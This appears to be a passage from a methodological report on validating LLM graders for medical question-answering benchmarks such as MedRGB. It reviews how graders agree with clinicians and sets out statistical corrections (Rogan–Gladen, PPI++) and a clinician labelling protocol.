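A more important case for tests with planted errors is Claude Opus 4.6, whose kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on unaltered medical concepts but only 0.24 on altered ones. Kappa can fall just because one verdict becomes rare, so the grader may not have got worse by as much as this suggests. Still, a researcher who had validated it only on unaltered concepts would not have seen the drop in agreement.

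### Short answers to Polish exam questions

The closest match to MedRGB's sub-answers comes from Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*. They took multiple-choice questions that made sense without their options, removed the options, and had models answer in their own words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then marked each answer as right or wrong, using the correct option as the reference answer.

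To check the grader, six medical experts each labelled 200 answers, with access to the reference answers. The answers came from four models. The researchers removed questions that experts marked as unclear or invalid, and all labels from one expert who disagreed with the others on a shared set of control items. On the remaining 743 answers, the kappa between experts and grader was 0.649.

The experts accepted 220 of these answers and the grader accepted 270. Those totals and the kappa are enough to work out the full table.

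| | Experts accept | Experts reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader accepts | 187 | 83 |
| Grader rejects | 33 | 440 |

The grader agreed with the experts on 84% of answers. It accepted 85% of the answers that experts thought right and rejected 84% of those they thought wrong. Because there were far more wrong answers than right ones, the grader wrongly accepted more answers than it wrongly rejected. It marked 36% of answers right, compared with 30% for the experts.

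Disagreement among experts doesn't seem to explain much of this. On the control items, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.921 for the five remaining experts. That figure is on the high side because it covers only 15 items and leaves out the expert who disagreed most. But it suggests that clinicians can agree well when marking short answers against a key, and that a grader with a kappa of 0.649 has plenty of room to improve.

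Lasik and colleagues also examined why graders disagree with experts. They ran seven more graders, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and a senior doctor reviewed 74 answers on which all seven had disagreed with the expert. In three cases, the official answer was medically outdated. The doctor sorted the other 71 by what was unusual about the answer, placing some in more than one category.

| What was unusual about the answer | Answers | Expert accepted, graders rejected | Expert rejected, graders accepted |
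| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It fitted a reasonable reading of the question that the key didn't intend | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| It added unnecessary content with a mistake in it | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| It used a medical term that doesn't exist | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| It was less specific than the key | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| It misspelled a medical term | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| It misused a real medical term | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The graders scored answers mostly on whether they contained the expected information. They passed answers that included it even when the rest was wrong, and failed answers that lacked it even when those answers were sensible responses to the question as worded. These graders followed the answer key too closely, whereas GPT-4o often ignored it in the swapped-reference study by Lee and colleagues.

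The expert whose labels the researchers had dropped accounts for 28 of the 71 answers. Without that expert, the number of alternative readings falls from 20 to 7, but the graders' tolerance of mistakes and bad terminology looks much the same.

### Rubric items and clinical judgment

Some graders mark long replies by answering a series of narrow questions about them. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in PhysAssistBench, which tests models as doctors' assistants in conversations built from real hospital records. The grader passes or fails each reply on several rubric items, such as whether the reported values are accurate and whether the model made anything up.

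Du and colleagues found 95.4% agreement between the grader and reviewers on 3,864 of these items. Some of that agreement could be due to chance, depending on how many items each passed. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.91 if both passed half the items but 0.52 if both passed 95%. All the items also came from one model's answers, and the grader could do worse on another model, which might write more loosely or make subtler mistakes.

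Agreement is lower when the rubric calls for clinical judgment. In the review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation tasks and from 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, September 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 with doctors on five tasks. It counted two scores as agreeing if they were within one point on a scale from 0 to 5, or within 10% of the maximum on the other scales.

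| Task | Doctors with each other | Best of the three graders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnoses for difficult published cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Decisions on managing patients | 95% | 84% (Claude) |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Emergency department diagnoses | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, on a 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |

The best grader did better than the doctors on three tasks, but the comparison favours the graders. Buckley and colleagues compared each grader with the doctors' agreed or average score, but compared the doctors with one another. As in the example of the two clinicians, a grader can do better in this comparison without being more accurate than one doctor.

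The last column also doesn't show how much the graders differed. On diagnostic reasoning, Gemini agreed with doctors 68% of the time, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. All three graded the same responses with the same rubric, yet Gemini awarded an average of 74% of the marks, as the doctors did, and Claude only 57%. No grader was consistently strict. Claude was the harshest of the three on the published cases, where it gave 71% against the doctors' 88%, and the most lenient on the emergency cases, where it gave 82% against their 78%. Adjusting Claude's scores on one of these tasks for its strictness on the other would therefore move them further from the doctors' scores.

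Training Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, on 93 doctor-scored responses from only two cases raised its agreement with doctors on diagnostic reasoning from 46% to 61%. Putting five scored examples in the prompt instead was unreliable, and it lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that the trained grader also reproduces the preferences and biases of the doctors who scored its examples.

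### Where graders go wrong when they check evidence

A grader without an answer key has to check each claim against medical literature. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, studied how this checking fails. Their system splits a model's answer into individual claims, retrieves ten passages for each, and has a grader decide whether the passages support the claim, refute it, conflict with one another or are inconclusive. Clinicians had already marked the factual errors in the answers.

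The researchers divided the grader's reasoning into six steps and classified the mistakes at each. The table covers the first four steps, with rates for some of the six graders they tested.

| Step | Typical mistake | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing passages | The grader overlooks passages that bear on the claim | Mistral Small 3, 20.6%; Qwen3.6, 12.5% |
| Reading them | The grader misunderstands a passage | Mistral Small 3, 16% |
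| Inferring from them | The grader concludes more than the passages support | Qwen3.6, 12.8%; GPT-5.4, 6.4% |
| Judging their strength | The grader is overconfident | GPT-5.4, 2.8%; the others, 9.6% to 15.3% |

In the last two steps, a grader can give a verdict that doesn't follow from its own reasoning, or rely on information that isn't in the passages.

GPT-5.4 reasoned without a mistake 89% of the time, the best of the six models, but it refuted only 25.6% of the errors that clinicians had found. Mistral Small 3 reasoned soundly 64% of the time but refuted 34.9% of the errors. Huang and colleagues attribute Mistral's result mostly to lucky guesses. GPT-5.4's low figure probably has more to do with the retrieved passages. Even with the best search method, only 14.5% of the passages met all five of the researchers' criteria, such as whether they concerned the right group of patients. For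 MedCPT, the retriever that MedRGB also uses, the figure was 2%.

These rates are based on Claude Opus 4.7's classifications of the mistakes. People checked 60 of its classifications of graders' reasoning, with an agreement of 0.8. The large differences between graders are probably real, but a gap of two or three points may not be.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A grader can also reach the same verdict as a clinician for a different reason, and percent agreement still counts this as a success. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three graders whether chatbot answers to patients' questions left out anything important. In one example about exercise, the clinician and the grader both called the answer incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen. The grader marked it incomplete for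 not listing conditions that make exercise risky, such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy.

The model graders and clinicians gave fully matching reasons for only 24.6% of the answers that both called incomplete, so many of their shared verdicts reflected little agreement about what was missing. When they disagreed, the graders had usually either objected to a gap that didn't matter or missed the clinician's point entirely.

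The graders were also poor at separating complete answers from incomplete ones. DeLucia and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a grader gives a randomly chosen complete answer a better score than a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the graders' values ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. In one set-up, GPT-5 Mini caught every incomplete answer, but only by labelling almost every answer incomplete, so its AUC was 0.50.

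One set-up gave much higher AUCs, from 0.85 to 0.93, but DeLucia and colleagues rightly set it aside because its "clinician" labels came from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 had applied a checklist written by clinicians, and the graders being tested used the same checklist, so the high figures mostly reflect agreement between models. Li, Akhtar and colleagues raise a related concern that a grader from the same family as the model it marks may lack the same piece of medical knowledge and so confidently accept the model's error.

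### Which findings apply to four-word sub-answers

Several of these problems shrink or disappear when the grader compares a four-word answer with a key. The grader has no passages to choose from, and such a short answer has little room for mistakes in unnecessary content, which caused 14 of the 71 Polish disagreements. Clinicians and graders also have fewer possible reasons for a verdict. If the key has "metformin" and the answer is "insulin", both will reject it because it's the wrong drug. Only half marks leave much room for them to agree for different reasons, since one may be rewarding the right drug and the other forgiving a vague dose.

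Grading still requires reading and inference. Huang and colleagues give the example of checking a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen against a passage that gives the dose per kilogram of body weight. A sub-answer and its key can differ in the same way, and a four-word answer won't include the patient's weight, which the grader would need to compare the two doses.

The Polish study's findings on vague answers, alternative readings and misspelled terms should apply to MedRGB almost unchanged. MedRGB's sub-questions may be especially open to alternative readings, because GPT-4o wrote each one from a single document and the tested model sees several. Tolerating misspellings is harmless for most words but risky for drug names. A lenient grader could mistake hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, for a misspelling of hydroxyzine, an antihistamine.

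The agreement figures don't carry over to other datasets, partly because they depend on the share of answers that are right. If only 3% of the sub-answers were right, as might happen in MedRGB when every document is false, a grader with the Polish grader's error rates would still show 84% agreement, but kappa would drop from 0.65 to 0.20. The grader would accept 18% of the answers.

MedRGB's grader must be much stricter than that with false documents, since GPT-3.5's score of 1.8 on PubMedQA means that at least 96% of its sub-answers scored zero. But those false answers were easy to reject, so a clinician who checked a sample from that run would probably agree with the grader nearly every time and learn almost nothing about how it treats answers that are almost right.

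High agreement on one task or one model's answers therefore can't validate a grader for another. To validate the MedRGB grader, clinicians would need to grade sub-answers from each of the three tested models, some written from true documents and some from false ones, with enough near-misses to test the half marks. Researchers could then use the clinicians' grades to correct the published scores.

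## Checking a grader against human labels and correcting its scores

A grader's mistakes distort its scores in a predictable way. If researchers know how often the grader accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, they can calculate the score that people would have given. To learn those error rates, they need people to grade a sample of the same answers.

### From the raw score to the true score

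Suppose a grader marks each answer right or wrong. Its raw score is the share of answers it accepts, which includes some of the wrong ones:

raw = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Here "true" means the share of answers that people would accept. Collecting the terms gives a straight line:

raw = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true + (1 − specificity)

If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the raw score is 0.6 × the true score + 0.3. Raw scores therefore range from 0.30 for a model that got everything wrong to 0.90 for one that got everything right. The raw score is too high for any model whose true score is below 0.75 and too low for any model above that.

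Solving for the true score gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true = (raw + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for graders. The table shows the correction applied to the scores that the grader above gave two models.

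| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Corrected score | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The line's slope is 0.6, so the grader shrank a 33-point difference to 20 points. This slope is Youden's J, calculated for the grader instead of for error flags.

The correction can also give impossible results. A raw score of 0.25 from this grader corrects to −0.08. Either the raw score was low by chance, or the error rates used in the correction are wrong for these answers.

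### The calibration sample and the margin of error

Researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, a set of answers that both people and the grader have marked. If the grader accepts 90 of the 100 answers that people accepted, its estimated sensitivity is 0.9. If it rejects 70 of the 100 that people rejected, its estimated specificity is 0.7.

The corrected score then has three sources of uncertainty:

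- The raw score comes from a limited number of graded answers (n).
- The sensitivity comes from a limited number of right answers in the calibration sample (m₁).
- The specificity comes from a limited number of wrong ones (m₀).

Each source adds a term to the variance, and a low J magnifies all three:

variance = [raw × (1 − raw) / n + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁ + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀] / J²

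A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the corrected score. Lee and colleagues adjust this slightly for small samples. With 2,500 graded answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the corrected scores of models A and B each have a margin of error of a little under 0.10. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the calibration sample, so grading more answers would barely narrow the intervals.

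Lee and colleagues give an example with the same grader, a raw score of 0.3 and an unlimited number of graded answers. They say that an interval narrower than 0.1 takes about 200 labels. If they mean 200 in total, their formula gives a larger number. With 100 labels of each kind the interval is 0.13 wide, and getting it below 0.1 takes about 180 of each kind. The example is also favourable, because a raw score of 0.3 corrects to zero and the interval loses its lower half, since a score can't be negative. With a raw score of 0.5, an interval 0.1 wide would take nearly 900 labels.

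Researchers can save some labels by dividing them unevenly between right and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling ten of each first, then using the grader's rough error rates to plan the rest. Under their rule, about 140 of 200 labels for model A would go to right answers. But nobody knows which answers are right until somebody has labelled them, so filling a quota of either kind can take many extra labels.

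### Whether the grader saves any work

The same people could mark a random sample of answers and report the average, without using a grader. This is often better than using a grader with the Rogan–Gladen correction. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, if a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 before the correction can beat direct marking, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are right. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot replies, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

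Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, made the same comparison for 56 pairings of a grader with a graded model on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Calibrating the grader took fewer labels than marking the answers directly in only six of the pairings, and in none on a similar set with images. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as direct marking. These figures leave out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers, so they favour the grader.

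### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labels to measure how far the grader's average is from the human average, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It then subtracts that difference from the grader's average on the unlabelled answers. If the grader's average on the labelled answers is 0.80 and the human average is 0.76, the grader's average is 0.04 too high, so a raw average of 0.82 on the unlabelled answers becomes 0.78.

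A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human average on the labelled answers and uses the grader only to adjust it:

estimate = human average + λ × (grader's average on the other answers − grader's average on the labelled ones)

The weight λ depends on how closely the grader's marks follow the human ones. At λ = 0 the method does not use the grader's marks, and at λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, provided that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being scored. The difference can be very large. On Chatbot Arena data with about 40 to 50 labels, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, so the widest Rogan–Gladen intervals were almost uninformative.

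In the Polish exam study, a medical example, the grader had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.84. The table shows how many expert labels each method would need to match the precision of 200 expert labels used alone, if the grader had also marked a very large number of answers.

| Method | Expert labels needed |
| --- | --- |
| Experts alone | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 265 |
| PPI | 145 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 114 |

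So this grader would save a lot of human labeling with PPI++ but require extra labeling with Rogan–Gladen. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the share of labels saved with PPI++ is about R², the share of the variation in human marks that the grader's marks explain. R² is 0.43 here, so PPI++ would save about 43% of the labels.

### When each method goes wrong

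PPI is biased if the share of right answers differs between the labelled answers and the answers being scored. If only 25% of the labelled answers are right, the grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 45% of them, which is 20 points too high. If 50% of the new answers are right, it accepts 60% of those, and PPI subtracts the 20 points and reports 40%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50%, because it corrects the score using sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on the share of answers that are right.

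This advantage disappears if the grader's error rates change. Rogan–Gladen is also unstable when J is small, because it divides by J. Chen and colleagues found that at a J of 0.2, its intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++, and with only about 20 labels, its estimates were also noticeably biased.

PPI can give wider intervals than human labels alone if the grader's scores correlate only weakly with those labels, as *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out. PPI++ should avoid this by choosing a small λ, but it has to estimate λ from the same few human labels. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested graders on work tasks from various occupations and found that intervals using a grader were 1% to 12% wider than intervals from human labels alone. The graders predicted human ratings no better than a simple statistical model based on the words in each response.

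For most tests of medical sub-answers, I would use PPI++ with a random human-labeled sample from every condition. Rogan–Gladen makes sense mainly when labels from one test have to be reused for another, and it then requires evidence that the grader's error rates are the same in both tests.

### What MedRGB's own scores reveal about its grader

Ngo and colleagues published no calibration sample, but their run with only false documents works as a partial one. An answer copied from a false document should get 0, so any higher score is a grading error.

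With five false documents, the highest average GPT-based score was 9.1, for GPT-4o-mini on BioASQ. The grader therefore gave full marks to at most 9.1% of those sub-answers. It gave 0 to at least 81.8%, because even if all the marks were half marks, only 18.2% of the sub-answers could have received any.

GPT-4o-mini flagged 13.6% of these documents. If it copied the false answer from each of the other 86.4%, as the prompt instructed for documents it judged correct, the grader gave marks to at most 21% of the copied answers (18.2 out of every 86.4). The same calculation for GPT-3.5 on PubMedQA gives a maximum of 4%. The real rates are probably lower, since some of the marks must have gone to models that supplied the true fact.

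The grader therefore rejects most answers copied from false documents. But those answers differ greatly from the answer key, so the run doesn't test near-misses. It also has too few correct answers to show much about how often the grader rejects them.

### Why one calibration may not serve every condition

The grader isn't given p, the share of correct documents, but p affects the kinds of wrong answers it grades. When the documents are false, most wrong answers copy what GPT-4o made up, whereas wrong answers based on true documents are ordinary mistakes, such as a vague term or the wrong part of a sentence.

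Suppose the grader rejects 99% of the copied inventions but only 70% of the ordinary slips, and models get 98% of the sub-answers wrong when the document is false and 20% wrong when it is true. The same grader then has a specificity of 0.99 at p = 0, 0.92 at p = 60 and 0.70 at p = 100.

A correction based on the wrong condition can make a score less accurate. With a sensitivity of 0.95, this grader would give a raw score of 0.82 at p = 100, where the true score is 0.80. If researchers corrected it with the specificity from p = 0, they would report 0.86.

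A grader's error rates also differ between the models it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded two small models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Mistral's J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
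| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared calibration turned a small lead into a large deficit, and its interval excludes the true difference. Only PPI++ gave the correct direction, but its interval also excludes the true difference. In mathematics, the two models scored almost the same and the grader's J values for them were not clearly different, yet the shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. A shared calibration can therefore be misleading even when a check finds no clear difference in J.

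In MedRGB's integration test with five documents, the models' GPT-based scores differ by at most 2.1 points on the same question set and mixture. If both models were right 80% of the time, a difference of less than three points in the grader's sensitivity could produce that gap. The grader's sensitivity could easily differ that much between two models if one gave wordier answers.

The remedy is to have people label some answers from every model and condition. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a more elaborate method that includes the grader's error rates in the estimate and can let them vary between groups of answers.

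### Correcting a three-level score

A grader that gives 1, 0.5 or 0 can make six kinds of mistake, so sensitivity and specificity are no longer enough. Lee and colleagues replace them with a table showing, for each human score, how often the grader gives each of the three scores. The rates below are invented.

| Human mark | Grader gives 1 | Grader gives 0.5 | Grader gives 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
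| 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 0 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

If F, H and W are the true shares of fully right, half-right and wrong answers, the share of answers the grader gives full marks is 0.90F + 0.30H + 0.05W. The other two columns give similar equations, and solving all three gives F, H and W. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a 3 × 3 table in place of two error rates.

How much the grader distorts the score depends heavily on the true shares of fully right, half right and wrong answers. If 70% are fully right, 10% half right and 20% wrong, the true score is 75 and the grader gives 74.3, because its mistakes nearly cancel. If 2% are fully right, 2% half right and 96% wrong, as might happen when every document is false, the true score is 3 and the same grader gives 15.1.

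A bigger table needs more labels because each row needs its own. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with six levels and 200 labels. The correction removed most of the bias, but the standard error for one middle level rose from 3.4 to 11.8 items out of 1,000. Half marks may be rare in MedRGB, and a row based on eight or ten answers would be nearly useless.

A simpler approach splits the score into two yes-or-no decisions: whether an answer deserves any credit, and whether it deserves full marks. MedRGB's score is the average of the two pass rates, so researchers can correct each rate and average the results. This takes four error rates instead of six. However, the grader in the table gives full marks to 30% of half-right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so the rate at which it wrongly gives full marks depends on the mix of the two.

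PPI subtracts the average difference between the grader's marks and the human ones, so it works on any scale and needs no error table. For scores with several levels, Chen and colleagues recommend finding the average human mark for each mark the grader gives, then substituting those averages for the grader's marks on all the answers.

### A protocol for a small study

Suppose researchers want to check the GPT-based scores of MedRGB's three models on PubMedQA when the five documents are either all true or all false. That makes six groups of 2,500 sub-answers each. A small study can leave out mixtures of true and false documents, because their GPT-based scores are close to a weighted average of the all-true and all-false scores.

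1. Before anyone labels anything, the researchers fix the grader's version and prompt, grade all 15,000 sub-answers and save the marks.
2. They sort each group by the grader's mark and draw 150 sub-answers at random within the marks. With true documents, they might take 90 that got 1, 30 that got 0.5 and 30 that got 0. With false documents, they take 120 that got 0 and up to 30 that got anything more.
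3. They write 200 near-misses by changing one detail in correct sub-answers: 50 with a wrong dose or unit, 50 with a reversed negation, 50 with a drug class in place of a drug, and 50 that swap acute and chronic disease. The same grader marks these too.
4. They shuffle all 1,100 items into one list. Each entry shows the sub-question, the reference answer and the sub-answer. It hides the grader's mark, the model's name and whether the document was false.
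5. Two clinicians separately mark every item 1, 0.5 or 0 under the grader's written rule. They also tick a box if the reference answer itself is wrong or out of date. A third clinician settles disagreements.

At 30 seconds an item, the labelling would take each of the two clinicians about nine hours. The blinding can't be perfect, because a clinician who reads that Parkinson's disease causes excessive hair growth will guess where the answer came from. Blinding still keeps the grader's marks from influencing the clinicians.

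*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) ran a similar check on a GPT-5-mini grader for questions about medical images. A blinded annotator agreed with the grader on 96.5% of a sample of free-text answers. The annotator wasn't a medical expert, and a non-expert may be able to match words to an answer key but not judge whether two drug names mean the same thing.

The researchers chose the sample by the grader's marks, so they can't simply average the clinicians' marks. The table shows invented results for one group with true documents.

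| Grader's mark | Sub-answers in the group | Labelled | Clinicians' average mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,900 | 90 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 30 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 350 | 30 | 0.10 |

The grader's raw score is 81.0. A plain average of the clinicians' 150 labels would be 67.0, which is far too low because the sample contains too many answers that the grader marked down. Weighting each row's average by the row's size gives (1,900 × 0.95 + 250 × 0.40 + 350 × 0.10) / 2,500, or 77.6. That is 3.4 points below the raw score, but the margin of error is about 3.7 points, so even 150 labels wouldn't quite establish that the grader was too generous.

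Sampling too evenly across the rows widens that margin. When Choi and colleagues estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy from 200 labels, sampling equally from groups of very different sizes gave a typical error of 4.6 points, against 2.5 when they sampled in proportion to size. The 90/30/30 split is a compromise that still provides enough half marks to examine.

Checking very low scores takes more labels. If clinicians review 120 sub-answers marked 0 and find that none deserved credit, the true share of such sub-answers that deserve credit could still be as high as 2.5%. That is more than GPT-3.5's whole score of 1.8 on PubMedQA with false documents. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such labels.

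As with error flags, margins of error should treat the main question as the unit. The usual method is to recalculate the result many times, each time drawing whole questions at random. Khanmohammadi and colleagues estimated the share of answers a system could accept without review while keeping errors below 20%. The estimate was 26.9% when they treated five models' answers to the same question as independent, but only 6.0% when they counted by question.

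Fiedler offers a checklist for reporting graders' scores. Adapted to MedRGB, with the extra checks above, it would have the researchers publish:

- the grader's exact version, settings and full prompt, and how it treats blank sub-answers;
- the number of sub-answers that got 1, 0.5 and 0 in each group, with the raw score;
- the 3 × 3 table of clinicians' and grader's marks for each group, as counts, with the sampling weights;
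- the corrected score and its interval, the method, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers;
- sensitivity, specificity and J for "any credit" and for "full marks", and how much J differs between models, all with intervals;
- the clinicians' agreement with each other, and the number of reference answers they rejected;
- the number of near-misses of each type that the grader passed.

The corrected score leaves out the near-misses because the researchers chose how many to include. With 50 of each type, the results are only rough. If the grader passed five wrong doses, the true rate at which it passes them could be from about 4% to 21%. If J is low, or clearly differs between two models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the correction that gives the most favourable estimate.
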